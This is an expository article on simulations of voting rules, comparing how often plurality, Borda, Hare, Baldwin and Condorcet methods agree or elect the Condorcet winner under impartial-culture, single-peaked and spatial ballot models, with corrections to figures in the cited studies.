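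In this three-candidate case, antiplurality elects b, so all scoring rules agree exactly when b also has the most first places. Then b must be the Condorcet winner, because the only voters who prefer a to b are those who put a first, and they can't be a majority if b has more first places than a. The same argument applies to c. The scoring rules therefore can't all agree on the wrong candidate. *Puzzle 46* proves this with linear programming.

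How often the rules agree depends on how the program draws the ballots. Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, makes all single-peaked rankings equally likely. A coin toss decides which of the two candidates at the ends of the line is ranked last, another decides which end candidate of the remaining line is ranked next to last, and so on. Vincent Conitzer's method picks the favourite first, with every candidate equally likely, and then tosses a coin for each next place to choose between the nearest unranked candidates on the left and right, until one side runs out.

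With three candidates, b gets half of the first places under Walsh's method and a third under Conitzer's. As the number of voters grows, the chance that all scoring rules agree approaches 100% under Walsh's method but only 33% under Conitzer's, which is lower than under IC.

Mousseau and colleagues worked out which scoring rules elect the middle candidate for any number of candidates. They also showed that, when m is odd, the middle candidate becomes the Condorcet winner in large electorates under both methods. These scoring rules therefore eventually agree with Copeland and every other rule that elects a Condorcet winner.

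- Under Walsh's method, a scoring rule elects the middle candidate if its points drop somewhere in the first ⌊m/2⌋ + 2 places, where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. Plurality and Borda always qualify. Antiplurality qualifies with three candidates but not with five, because then three candidates are never last.
- Under Conitzer's method, Borda qualifies, and so does giving one point to each of the top half of places, rounded up. Plurality doesn't. Every candidate expects the same number of first places, so in a large electorate plurality picks the middle candidate one time in m. With five candidates, it agrees with Borda only about 20% of the time.

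Their conclusion that large families of rules agree much more often on single-peaked ballots than under IC holds for Walsh's method, but under Conitzer's method the most widely used rule is an exception.

The following probabilities are guaranteed minimums, not measured rates. With five candidates and n voters under Walsh's method, plurality elects the middle candidate with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/128), which is 98% for 600 voters. For Borda under Conitzer's method, the minimum is 1 − 2e^(−9n/3200), or 99% for 2,000 voters.

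The proof appears to omit a factor of m−1, which is needed because any of the four rivals could overtake the middle candidate. Including it lowers the minimums to 93% and 97%. The correction hardly matters because these bounds are very conservative. A normal approximation suggests that, under Walsh's method, plurality elects the middle candidate about nine times in ten with only 101 voters and almost always with 600.

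An even number of candidates is a more serious problem. With four candidates, the formula becomes 1 − 2e^(−n/32), which passes 60% at 52 voters. But two middle candidates now have equal prospects, and the formula applies to the chance that plurality elects either of them, so Borda could still elect the other.

### Testing simulations, and testing the exact values

A researcher can check a new program on three candidates before using it on ten. Over 10,000 IC elections with large electorates, the standard error of the agreement rate between plurality and Borda is 0.43 percentage points, so a correct program should report between 74.9% and 76.7% about 95% of the time. The electorates have to be large because the exact values ignore ties. With 10,000 voters, plurality ties in less than 1% of elections. Peek's 70.5% with 50 voters is well outside the range, and ties probably explain most of the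 gap.

Some pairs of rules are better than others for testing whether a program draws ballots from the right model. Plurality and Borda agree 6.6 points more often under IAC than under IC, so checking their agreement rate would reveal the wrong model. The agreement rate of plurality and antiplurality differs by only 1.2 points between the two models, so a check of that pair could easily miss the mistake.

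Simulations can also reveal errors in exact work. *Puzzle 46* attributes to Saari and Tataru's *The likelihood of dubious election outcomes* (1999) a chance of about 69% that two scoring rules elect different winners in a large three-candidate IC election, but the page's own simulation gave 47%. *The probability that all weighted scoring rules elect the same winner* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2000) also used simulation and reported agreement 53.5% of the time, or disagreement 46.5% of the time, which matches both the page's simulation and Gehrlein and Fishburn's 1983 formula. The 69% may have been meant for full rankings, since plurality and antiplurality rank the three candidates differently in about 67% of large IC elections.

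### Four and five candidates

With m candidates, all scoring rules agree exactly when m−1 of them do: the rules that give one point to each of the top k places, for k from 1 to m−1. Merlin and colleagues credit this condition to Saari. Comparing plurality with antiplurality is therefore enough for three candidates, but four candidates require comparing three rules, and five require four. In Gehrlein and Lepelley's simulations, the chance of agreement falls significantly as candidates are added.

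The exact calculations also become much harder, because each ranking adds a dimension. Four candidates have 24 rankings and five have 120, so the solids have 23 and 119 dimensions. Bruns and Ichim did both, the second in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021). Together with the three-candidate results, their work gives these percentages of all large IAC elections:

| | m=3 | m=4 | m=5 |
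|---|---|---|---|
| There is a Condorcet winner | 93.8 | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| Plurality elects that candidate | 82.6 | 62.3 | 46.2 |
| Plurality and Borda both do | 76.7 | 56.3 | – |
| Plurality, Borda and antiplurality all do | 49.7 | 31.3 | – |

Bruns and Ichim were surprised that the 31.3% chance was so small. The chance that all scoring rules elect the Condorcet winner must be even smaller, because a rule that gives one point to each of the top two places could disagree with the other three.

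The third row lets us extend the dispute rate for the five rules to four candidates. With four candidates, as with three, Copeland always ties when there is no Condorcet winner. Hare can now eliminate a Condorcet winner who led on first places, if that candidate falls to third in the second round, but this happens in only 0.34% of elections with a Condorcet winner. The five rules therefore disagree in about 44% of large IAC elections with four candidates, up from 23.3% with three.

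The last column has gaps where the exact method cannot yet compute the result. With five candidates, Bruns and Ichim could handle at most eight inequalities on their hardware. Making a candidate the Condorcet winner requires four inequalities, and making the same candidate the plurality winner requires four more. Making that candidate the Borda winner too would bring the total to twelve. Even with four candidates, calculating the 31.3% figure took 34 gigabytes of memory and nearly five hours on 20 parallel threads.

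Every simulated frequency has a standard error, so Bruns and Ichim are a little harsh when they complain that simulations give only approximate answers without clear error bounds. Their own comparison is also reassuring, because earlier simulations with five candidates came close to the exact Condorcet efficiencies: 61.39% against an exact 61.43% for plurality, 50.90% against 50.90% for antiplurality, and 85.41% against 85.44% for Borda. With six candidates, the exact calculation would involve 719 dimensions, while a simulation would only have to shuffle one more name on each ballot.

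## Where equally likely rankings and spatial models part: Chamberlin, Cohen and Merrill

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, measured how often plurality, Borda, Hare and Coombs elect the Condorcet winner, first under IC and then in a spatial model with four candidates and four issue dimensions. Coombs works like Hare but removes the candidate with the most last places. In the spatial model they varied the dispersion, meaning the spread of the candidates' opinions relative to the voters'. At 1.0 (medium) the two groups are equally spread out. At 0.4 (low) the candidates bunch near the middle, and at 1.5 (high) they spread wider than the voters.

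Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, an article that argues for a Condorcet rule, reprints their efficiencies in percent:

| Ballots | Voters | Plurality | Borda | Hare | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 21 | 69 | 86 | 92 | 93 |
| IC | 1,000 | 69 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| Low dispersion | 21 | 59 | 83 | 72 | 96 |
| Low dispersion | 1,000 | 27 | 85 | 32 | 81 |
| Medium dispersion | 21 | 53 | 83 | 75 | 98 |
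| Medium dispersion | 1,000 | 33 | 86 | 60 | 99 |
| High dispersion | 21 | 77 | 92 | 90 | 99 |
| High dispersion | 1,000 | 70 | 97 | 84 | 99 |

Under IC, Hare beats Borda and scores 92% with either number of voters. When the candidates are bunched, Hare's score falls from 72% to 32% as the electorate grows, while Borda's stays near 85%. Plurality scores 27% with the larger electorate, compared with 25% for picking one of the four candidates at random.

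### Under IC, candidates matter and voters hardly do

Two other simulations confirm the IC half of this table. In *Voting Methods: A Simulation*, Ludwin (1976) generated 10,000 elections with random preferences. Plurality disagreed with the Condorcet criterion in 31% of them and with Borda in 24%. The exact values for three candidates in a large IC electorate are 30.9% and 24.2%. Ludwin concluded that plurality picks the "wrong" candidate too often to be a valid measure of what voters prefer.

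Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, compared 16 procedures on random rankings, with up to 20 candidates and 10,000 elections per setting. These are some of the results for 25 voters, in percent:

| | m=3 | m=5 | m=10 | m=20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with a Condorcet winner | 91.8 | 75.5 | 52.5 | 33.4 |
| Plurality's efficiency | 73.6 | 54.2 | 34.4 | 19.3 |
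| Borda's efficiency | 87.9 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Hare's efficiency, removing tied candidates together | 93.8 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| Hare's efficiency, stopping without a winner at any tie | 82.3 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Borda overtakes Hare between five and seven candidates and barely declines after that. With five candidates, increasing the number of voters from 25 to 225 raises plurality from 54.2% to 54.6%, Borda from 83.0% to 84.7% and Hare from 85.1% to 88.3%. Adding a single voter to the original 25 raises Borda more, to 92.7%. An even number of voters also inflated Borda's score in Peek's results. Vandercruyssen concludes that for most procedures, whether the number of voters is odd or even matters more than how large it is.

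The zeros in the last row are correct. If no round of Hare has a tie for last place, each candidate removed must have more first places than the one removed before. With ten candidates, the first four removed have at least 0, 1, 2 and 3. The lowest of the remaining six then has at least 4 and the other five have at least 5 each, so there must be at least 29 voters. With nine candidates, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 24 voters, and in 0.11% of the simulated elections with a Condorcet winner, that candidate was also the strict Hare winner.

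Ties also explain most of the gap between these results and the best-known ones, from Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984). With 25 voters and five candidates, Merrill reports 62.1% for plurality. Vandercruyssen's figure is 54.2% with shared wins counted as failures, and counting them as successes gives 69.9%. Merrill's figure is halfway between these, about what breaking ties at random would give. For Hare, Merrill reports 89.1% with 25 voters and 88% with 1,000. Vandercruyssen's 85.1% is probably lower because the program, like Peek's, removes tied candidates together.

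### How a central candidate loses

Suppose voters are evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1, with candidate L at 0.40, M at 0.50 and R at 0.62. L is the first choice of the 45% of voters below 0.45, R is the first choice of the 44% above 0.56, and M is the first choice of the 11% in between.

M still beats L by 55 to 45 and R by 56 to 44 head to head. Plurality elects L, and so does Hare, which removes M and leaves L to beat R by 51 to 49. Borda elects M, with 111 points per hundred voters against 96 for L and 93 for R. Under Borda, a candidate whom nearly everyone ranks first or second scores well even with few first places.

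M's share of first places is half the distance between L and R, wherever M stands between them. If L moves out to 0.10 and R to 0.92, M gets 41% of first places, L gets 30% and R gets 29%, and all five rules elect M. Dispersion therefore affects plurality and Hare strongly, and Borda much less.

The same thing happens with more candidates. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) simulated elections with five candidates on a line, and Hare's final round usually had one candidate from the left of centre and one from the right. In Chamberlin and Cohen's elections with low dispersion and 1,000 voters, the Condorcet winner was the candidate nearest the centre of the electorate in 87% of cases. Borda elected the nearest candidate 81% of the time, Hare 33% and plurality 23%. Plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre 38% of the time. Accurate Democracy attributes this to a lack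 of competition, since a candidate at one edge has that part of the electorate to themselves while the others split the middle.

More voters make the squeeze worse here because the central candidate often gets a few extra first places by chance in a sample of 21, but rarely in a sample of 1,000. Under IC every candidate has the same expected support, so adding voters does not produce a squeeze.

### Merrill's elections with five candidates

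Merrill drew voters and candidates from multivariate normal distributions and varied the number of candidates, the number of issues, the dispersion, and the correlation between a voter's positions on different issues. The figures below, for five candidates and 1,000 voters, come from Merrill's *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic* (1988), as reprinted by Accurate Democracy.

| Dispersion | Issues | Correlation | Plurality | Hare | Borda |
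|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IC) | – | – | 60 | 88 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 57 | 78 | 86 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 67 | 86 | 89 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 61 | 83 | 89 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 81 | 97 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 28 | 50 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 38 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 42 | 72 | 88 |

An independent rerun of the 1984 study gives good reason to trust the reprint. The rerun is in endolith's *Examples*, a collection of scripts for an election simulator. For these three rules, every spatial figure in the rerun is within four points of the one above, and the rerun's lowest scores are 21.7% for plurality and 35.9% for Hare.

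Chamberlin and Cohen's figures are harder to reconcile with Merrill's. With four issues and a dispersion of 1.0, they put Hare at 60% for four candidates, while Merrill puts it at 86% or 97% for five. Hare should do worse with more candidates, so the two spatial models must differ in some other way. Stronger correlation between the issues or a different measure of spread could explain the gap. Chamberlin and Cohen's 32% is close to Merrill's 34%, but the two figures come from different settings.

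Cycles explain little of these differences. A Condorcet winner exists in 76% of Merrill's IC elections and in at least 98% of the spatial ones. Nearly all disagreements between Hare and Copeland in the spatial elections occur because Hare fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

The efficiencies also put bounds on how often the outcome is disputed. In the least favourable setting, plurality misses 79% of Condorcet winners, while Copeland and sequential pairwise voting elect all of them, so at least 77% of elections are disputed. In the most favourable setting, plurality misses 19%, Borda 8% and Hare 3%, so between about 19% and 31% of elections are disputed. For IC with five candidates and 50 voters, Peek's results gave a lower bound of 55%. Bunched candidates can produce far more disputes than IC with hardly any cycles, although IC is sometimes treated as the model in which voting rules disagree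 most.

Merrill also measured the average benefit to voters, on a scale where picking a candidate at random scores 0 and always picking the candidate with the highest average benefit scores 100. Under IC, plurality scores 70, Hare 82 and Borda 95. With a dispersion of 0.5, two issues and correlated opinions, Borda scores 97, Hare 40 and plurality −1, very slightly worse than picking at random.

### The size of each effect

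The rerun also varies the number of candidates. These are Condorcet efficiencies in percent, with two correlated issues in the spatial elections:

| Rule | Ballots | m=3 | m=4 | m=5 | m=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | IC | 79.1 | 68.4 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| Plurality | Dispersion 1.0 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Plurality | Dispersion 0.5 | 55.9 | 34.7 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Hare | IC | 96.2 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 83.7 |
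| Hare | Dispersion 1.0 | 94.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 65.2 |
| Hare | Dispersion 0.5 | 72.2 | 50.3 | 35.8 | 19.7 |
| Borda | IC | 90.9 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Borda | Dispersion 1.0 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Borda | Dispersion 0.5 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |

With seven bunched candidates, plurality elects the Condorcet winner 8.5% of the time, less than the 14.3% expected from picking a candidate at random. With three or four candidates and a dispersion of 1.0, plurality does about as well as under IC, so a researcher who tested only those cases might conclude that the ballot model makes no difference.

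Merrill later fitted a logistic regression to simulations like these. It treats each setting as multiplying the odds of success, where odds of 4 to 1 mean a success rate of 80%. A rougher calculation from the rerun, averaging the log-odds over the other settings, gives these multipliers:

| Change | Plurality | Hare | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion 1.0 instead of 0.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Four issues instead of two | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
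| Uncorrelated issues instead of a correlation of 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Three candidates instead of seven, at dispersion 0.5 | 14 | 11 | 2.0 |

The first three rows are for five candidates, and the last is for two correlated issues. Every change helps every rule, but Borda gains little from any of them.

Extra issues help because they make a central candidate harder to surround. Two rivals can surround a candidate on a line, but it takes at least three in two dimensions and five in four, and a candidate in a five-candidate election has only four rivals. Correlation has the opposite effect because it brings the voters closer to a single line.

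Accurate Democracy reports, from Merrill's book, that Hare's efficiency falls in a polarised society and rises when voters are unsure where the candidates stand. Polarisation leaves fewer voters in the middle to rank a central candidate first. Uncertainty probably helps by making voters see candidates as further apart than they are, which is much like raising the dispersion.

### Five or six candidates on a line

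Vandercruyssen also ran 25-voter elections with random single-peaked ballots. With five candidates, Hare's efficiency was lower than under unrestricted random rankings (77.6% against 85.1%), but with six it was higher (83.4% against 81.7%). Vandercruyssen left this puzzling difference to future work.

The squeeze can explain both changes. Suppose all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, as in Walsh's method, which fits Vandercruyssen's other figures. With five candidates and 25 voters, the expected numbers of first places from left to right are 1.6, 6.3, 9.4, 6.3 and 1.6. Hare usually removes the two end candidates first, and their votes go to their neighbours. The remaining three then have expected totals of 7.8, 9.4 and 7.8. With so few voters, the middle candidate, who is nearly always the Condorcet winner, can easily come last by chance.

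With six candidates, the two middle candidates share the lead, averaging 7.8 first places each. They usually meet in the last round, where a Condorcet winner can't lose. The five-candidate problem should also shrink in larger electorates, since the middle candidate is ahead on average. With Chamberlin and Cohen's bunched candidates, however, the central candidate was behind on average, so adding voters made that candidate more likely to trail.

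### Reasons for the squeeze to be weaker in practice

A dispersion of 0.5 is somewhat plausible, since candidates who want votes have a reason to move towards the middle, where most of the voters are. But if candidates who stand close together do worse under plurality and Hare, they also have a reason to move apart. Merrill's spatial results suggest that under plurality, runoff and Hare, candidates who want to win would not all converge on the median. Hare may therefore do worst when candidates are in positions they would try to leave.

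The simulations also assume that every voter ranks every candidate. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses data from a large American survey to adapt an earlier spatial model to include incomplete ballots. It finds that the differences between Hare and Condorcet methods "largely disappear".

The three-candidate example shows how this can happen. M beats L only because R's supporters rank M second. If a quarter of them list only R, M's vote against L drops from 55 to 44, and L still has 45. L also beats R by 51 to 49, so L is now the Condorcet winner. Hare still elects L, so the two methods now agree, although no voter or candidate has changed position. The paper cautions that real preferences may not be even approximately single-peaked, and it does not treat the result as an argument against Condorcet methods.

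All these efficiencies also assume sincere voting. Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, simulated small electorates whose members know one another's preferences well enough to vote strategically. With sincere voters, Borda was the most efficient of three rules, followed by approval voting and then plurality. With strategic voters, plurality ranked first, Borda second and approval voting last on one of the two efficiency measures.

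## The same rules on uniform and spatial ballots: the Temple University study

Chamberlin, Cohen and Merrill measured each rule against the Condorcet winner, and their voters ranked every candidate. In *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia and Sivek also compared the rules with one another, and voters in their spatial elections could leave candidates off the ballot. They ran the same rules on several ballot models and varied the number of candidates and voters.

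Their text is an unfinished draft, dated 17 October 2023. It has a placeholder paragraph and refers to a missing appendix, and one table puts the winner's nearest rival farther away than the average rival, which is impossible. In August 2026 the second author's CV, Sivek (2026), still did not list it among the published papers. Some of the draft's figures look misprinted, but known values for IC help to correct them.

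### Four and six candidates in two dimensions

In the spatial elections, voters ranked candidates by distance and left off any candidate more than twice as far away as the nearest. Calia and Sivek ran 1,000 elections in two dimensions and 1,000 in three for each combination of 4 or 6 candidates and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 voters. They don't give the distribution of the points, so their elections can't be matched to one of Merrill's dispersions.

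Besides the familiar rules, they included Baldwin's, which works like Hare but removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. These are percentages for two dimensions:

| | m=4, n=100 | m=4, n=10,000 | m=6, n=100 | m=6, n=10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a Condorcet winner | 97.6 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 99.1 |
| Borda elects that candidate | 89.5 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Hare does | 91.4 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
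| Baldwin does | 87.6 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| Plurality does | 80.6 | 80.2 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| Borda–plurality agreement | 75.3 | 75.6 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Borda–Hare | 85.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| Plurality–Hare | 85.0 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Baldwin–Hare | 83.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 64.6 |

With 10,000 voters, plurality and Borda choose different winners in at least 24% of four-candidate elections and at least 45% of six-candidate ones. Cycles can't explain this disagreement, since nearly all of these elections have a Condorcet winner.

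Most pairs of rules agree more often in three dimensions than in two. With six candidates and 10,000 voters, for instance, Borda and Hare agree in 81.8% of elections, nine points more than in two dimensions. A central candidate is harder to surround in three dimensions, but the ballots are probably longer too. If a voter's nearest candidate is at distance d, the region between d and the cut-off at 2d is three times as large as the region within d in two dimensions and seven times as large in three, so more of the other candidates fall inside the cut-off in three dimensions.

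### Which differences exceed sampling error

With 1,000 elections per cell, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points for a rate and 2.2 points for the difference between two cells.

Going from four candidates to six lowers agreement between Borda and plurality by 16.7 percentage points with 100 voters (about eight standard errors) and by 21.1 points with 10,000 (about ten). After the same correction for chance as for Peek's results, agreement with 10,000 voters still falls from 67% to 45%.

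The other pairs also agree less often with six candidates than with four. The draft has ten pairs, counting each rule's agreement with the Condorcet winner, and each pair has results for three electorate sizes and two numbers of dimensions. Agreement falls in all 60 comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in all but two, both of them for Borda and Baldwin in three dimensions.

The number of voters has a much weaker effect. Going from 100 voters to 10,000 changes Borda–plurality agreement by 0.3 points with four candidates and by 4.1 points with six. The second change is 1.9 standard errors, so it could be real, and running 4,000 elections per cell would probably have shown whether it is. Only seven of the 40 comparisons between 100 and 10,000 voters show differences of more than two standard errors, though chance alone would produce about two.

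In three of those seven, Borda elects the Condorcet winner more often in larger electorates. Averaged over the four settings, the rise is 3.3 points, nearly five standard errors. But this may only be because more elections have a Condorcet winner as the electorate grows.

The draft's section on uniform ballots says that its Condorcet figures count only elections with a Condorcet winner, but its own numbers contradict this. On complete ballots, Baldwin always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so Baldwin and Condorcet would agree 100% of the time if the figures counted only those elections. In another of the draft's tables, which appears to use complete ballots, their agreement rate equals the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in eight of nine cells. The ninth has 86.3% against 83.6%, apparently because two digits were swapped. These Condorcet figures must therefore be shares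 of all elections.

If Calia and Sivek calculated the spatial columns the same way, dividing Borda's figures by the share of elections with a Condorcet winner gives its efficiency. That efficiency then rises by an average of only 0.7 points from 100 voters to 10,000, about one standard error. The share of elections with a Condorcet winner does clearly change, and ties probably account for much of that change, since all three electorates have an even number of voters. Ties could also occur with an odd number, because a ballot that lists neither of two candidates counts for neither.

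### Uniform ballots

The draft's uniform ballots follow the impartial culture (IC) model. In one table, 62.1% of elections with 500 to 16,000 voters have a Condorcet winner, as do 57.8% of those with 5 to 150 voters, or about 60% overall. The same table lists Borda as electing the Condorcet winner in 71.9% of the larger elections, even though only 62.1% of them have one.

Swapping the two figures for the larger electorates resolves this. The table doesn't give the number of candidates, but five fits well. The formula in Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari gives a limit of about 75% for five candidates, and electorates with an even number of voters would lower the average to about 72%. Borda's efficiency is then 62.1/71.9, or 86%, the same as in the rerun of Merrill's study for five candidates under IC. So the larger electorates probably had a Condorcet winner 72% of the time.

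With that correction, the larger uniform electorates compare with the two-dimensional elections at 10,000 voters as follows, in percent of all elections:

| | Uniform, m=5 | Spatial, m=4 | Spatial, m=6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a Condorcet winner | 71.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Borda elects that candidate | 62.1 | 94.1 | 85.5 |
| Plurality does | 40.9 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Borda–plurality agreement | 54.1 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
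| Plurality–Hare | 54.8 | 84.4 | 71.7 |
| Baldwin–Hare | 82.0 | 83.9 | 64.6 |

Plurality agrees with Borda about as often on uniform ballots with five candidates as on spatial ballots with six. Counting only elections with a Condorcet winner raises Borda's figure on uniform ballots from 62% to 86%, the same as its figure on spatial ballots with six candidates, and raises plurality's from 41% to 57%. The spatial figures hardly change. Most of the apparent gap between the models in the second row is therefore due to the shortage of Condorcet winners under IC.

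Pooling electorates of different sizes also obscures the effect of the number of voters. In one row, which averages uniform elections with 5, 10, 20 and 50 voters, Baldwin elects the Condorcet winner 55.2% of the time. With five candidates, a Condorcet winner exists 80% of the time with 5 voters. For an even number of voters n, the 1/√n term described by Caizergues and colleagues is about −1.5/√n for five candidates, and a fuller normal approximation gives 37% with 10 voters, 47% with 20 and 56% with 50. These four values average 55%. The pooled figure is accurate, but it matches only the largest electorate and does not show the drop of more than 40 points between 5 voters and 10.

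Borda and plurality agree in 56.9% of the uniform elections with 5 to 150 voters and in 54.1% of those with 500 to 16,000. The difference is about ten standard errors, given 60,000 elections in the first group and 90,000 in the second. It may come from tie-breaking rather than a real effect of electorate size, because a program that breaks ties in a fixed order of candidates records extra agreement in small electorates, where ties are more common.

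*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper mainly about real elections, reports similar five-candidate simulations. Both texts report that agreement levels off as voters are added, and that a proof is missing. The central limit theorem provides one. The winner under each of these rules depends only on how far the count of each ranking deviates from its average, and multiplying every deviation by the same number doesn't change the winner. As the number of voters n grows, the deviations divided by √n approach a fixed normal distribution, so the agreement rates approach fixed limits.

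### Giving some candidates an advantage

The number of voters matters far more when some candidates start ahead. For another set of elections, Calia and Sivek gave each candidate a random weight, averaging 1/m with a standard deviation one-fifth of that. Each place on a ballot then went to one of the remaining candidates with probability proportional to weight. Borda and plurality agreed this often, in percent:

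| Voters | m=4 | m=5 | m=6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 64.3 |
| 1,000 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| 10,000 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 95.4 |

Suppose two of five candidates have weights of 0.24 and 0.20. The first ranks above the second on 0.24/0.44 of ballots, or 54.5%. With 100 voters, the expected margin is 9 votes and its standard deviation is 10, so the weaker candidate often wins. With 10,000 voters, the expected margin is 909 votes and the standard deviation is 100, so every rule elects the candidate with the largest weight unless the top two are almost equal. Adding candidates lowers agreement by 16 points at 100 voters but changes it by only 1.5 points at 10,000, which is less than two standard errors.

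### Ballots that leave candidates off

The spatial ballots differ from the uniform ones in being incomplete as well as spatial. How often Baldwin misses a Condorcet winner gives a measure of how much the incompleteness matters. Borda scores add up head-to-head votes, so on complete ballots a Condorcet winner's score is always above average and Baldwin never removes them. Any misses are therefore due to incomplete ballots. If the spatial columns are shares of all elections, Baldwin misses a Condorcet winner in 10% of two-dimensional elections with four candidates and 10,000 voters, and in 22% with six candidates.

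A 13-voter election shows how:

- 3 voters with a > b > c,
- 2 voters with a > c > b,
- 4 voters who list only b,
- 4 voters who list only c.

Candidate a beats each rival by 5 to 4 and also has the most first places. If a first place is worth 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and an unlisted candidate gets nothing, then a has 15 points, b has 20 and c has 19. Candidate a scores lowest because its supporters also give points to b and c, while the other voters give no points to a. Baldwin's rule therefore eliminates a first and then elects b.

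The result depends on how the rule scores short ballots. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, describe a version in which a ballot with k names gives k points to the first, k−1 to the second, and so on. A ballot with one name then gives that candidate one point, and candidate a wins the example with 15 points against 12 and 11. In a third version, the unlisted candidates share the unused points equally. Calia and Sivek give 1 point to the last candidate listed and 0 to anyone unlisted, which could describe the k-point version. In their companion paper, however, a first place always receives full points.

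The points given to unlisted candidates also affect voters' strategy. Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect*, shows that voters can never help a preferred candidate win under a scoring rule by shortening their ballots if every unlisted candidate gets the points for the next unused place. If unlisted candidates get no points, shortening a ballot can help a preferred candidate win under every scoring rule except plurality.

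If every voter listed only one candidate, all these rules would elect the same one. Calia and colleagues conjecture that disagreement increases as such ballots become less common. This can't be true over the whole range for Baldwin and the Condorcet winner, which always agree when every ballot lists one candidate or every ballot is complete, and disagree only in some cases between these extremes.

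Other simulations suggest that the effect of short ballots depends on both the ballot model and why voters stop ranking. Stein (2023), in *Partially Informed Elections*, cut all the ballots in an election to the same length and checked whether the winner changed. Stein tested four rules with four to seven candidates and 1,000 elections per setting. The winner changed more often when there were fewer voters or the ballots were closer to IC. Short ballots would therefore probably have changed the winner in Calia and Sivek's uniform elections at least as often as in their spatial ones.

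*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* compares two ways of shortening ballots. In its four-candidate elections with polarised voters, the Hare winner was on average 40.6% farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner when all ballots were complete. When voters left off everyone beyond a fixed distance, the gap shrank to 2.8%. Shortening ballots at random left a larger gap in some states. In one setting, the two winners' average distances from the median voter were nearly equal even though Hare and Condorcet chose different winners in about 35% of elections.

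Under Calia and Sivek's cut-off, a voter very close to one candidate lists nobody else, while a voter far from all of them may rank everyone. A fixed-distance cut-off avoids this oddity.

### Voters who prefer a strong stand

In the draft's mixed model, voters like candidates who are close to them and candidates who take a strong stand on their side of an issue. A candidate's appeal is minus the distance to the voter, plus β times the product of their positions (summed over issues), plus a small random term. The draft prints the distance with a plus sign, which would reward candidates for being far away. Suppose β is 1 and a voter is at 0.6 on a single issue. A candidate at 0.4 scores −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04, and one at 0.9 scores −0.3 + 0.54 = 0.24, so the voter prefers the more extreme candidate even though the other is closer.

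Calia and Sivek ran this model twice, with these results in percent:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| There is a Condorcet winner | 99.7 | 87.6 |
| Borda elects that candidate | 92.3 | 73.1 |
| Hare does | 85.4 | 76.3 |
| Plurality does | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| Borda–plurality agreement | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| Borda–Hare | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| Plurality–Hare | 70.1 | 69.0 |

The first run had 5,000 elections with varying numbers of candidates and voters, so its rates can't be matched to a particular column of the earlier tables. The second had 1,000 elections with five candidates and 500 voters, each with a 20% chance of ranking everyone. Its positions ran from −100 to 100 instead of −1 to 1, and its β was 0.05, equivalent to 5 on the first run's scale, so strong stands counted five times as much relative to distance.

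That change probably explains the missing Condorcet winners. If only the product of positions mattered, a line through the centre would separate the voters who prefer a to b from those who prefer b to a. With voters spread evenly around the centre, about half would fall on each side, and every contest would be nearly tied, as under IC.

Borda and plurality were the only pair of rules that agreed more often in the second run, by about three standard errors. Short ballots may be the reason, since a ballot with one name supports the same candidate under both rules.

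## Why equally likely rankings are an exceptional case

Under IC, each voter is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two candidates A and B, so A's margin over B averages zero however many voters there are. With n voters, the margin's standard deviation is √n votes, or 1,000 votes in an electorate of a million. One of the two will almost certainly win, but a second random draw of a million ballots would be about equally likely to favor either candidate.

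If each voter instead prefers A to B with probability 0.51, A's expected margin is 0.02n votes. That grows faster than the standard deviation, so a large enough electorate does settle the contest:

| Voters | A's expected margin | Standard deviation | A wins | A wins under IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 10,001 | 200 | 100 | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000,001 | 20,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

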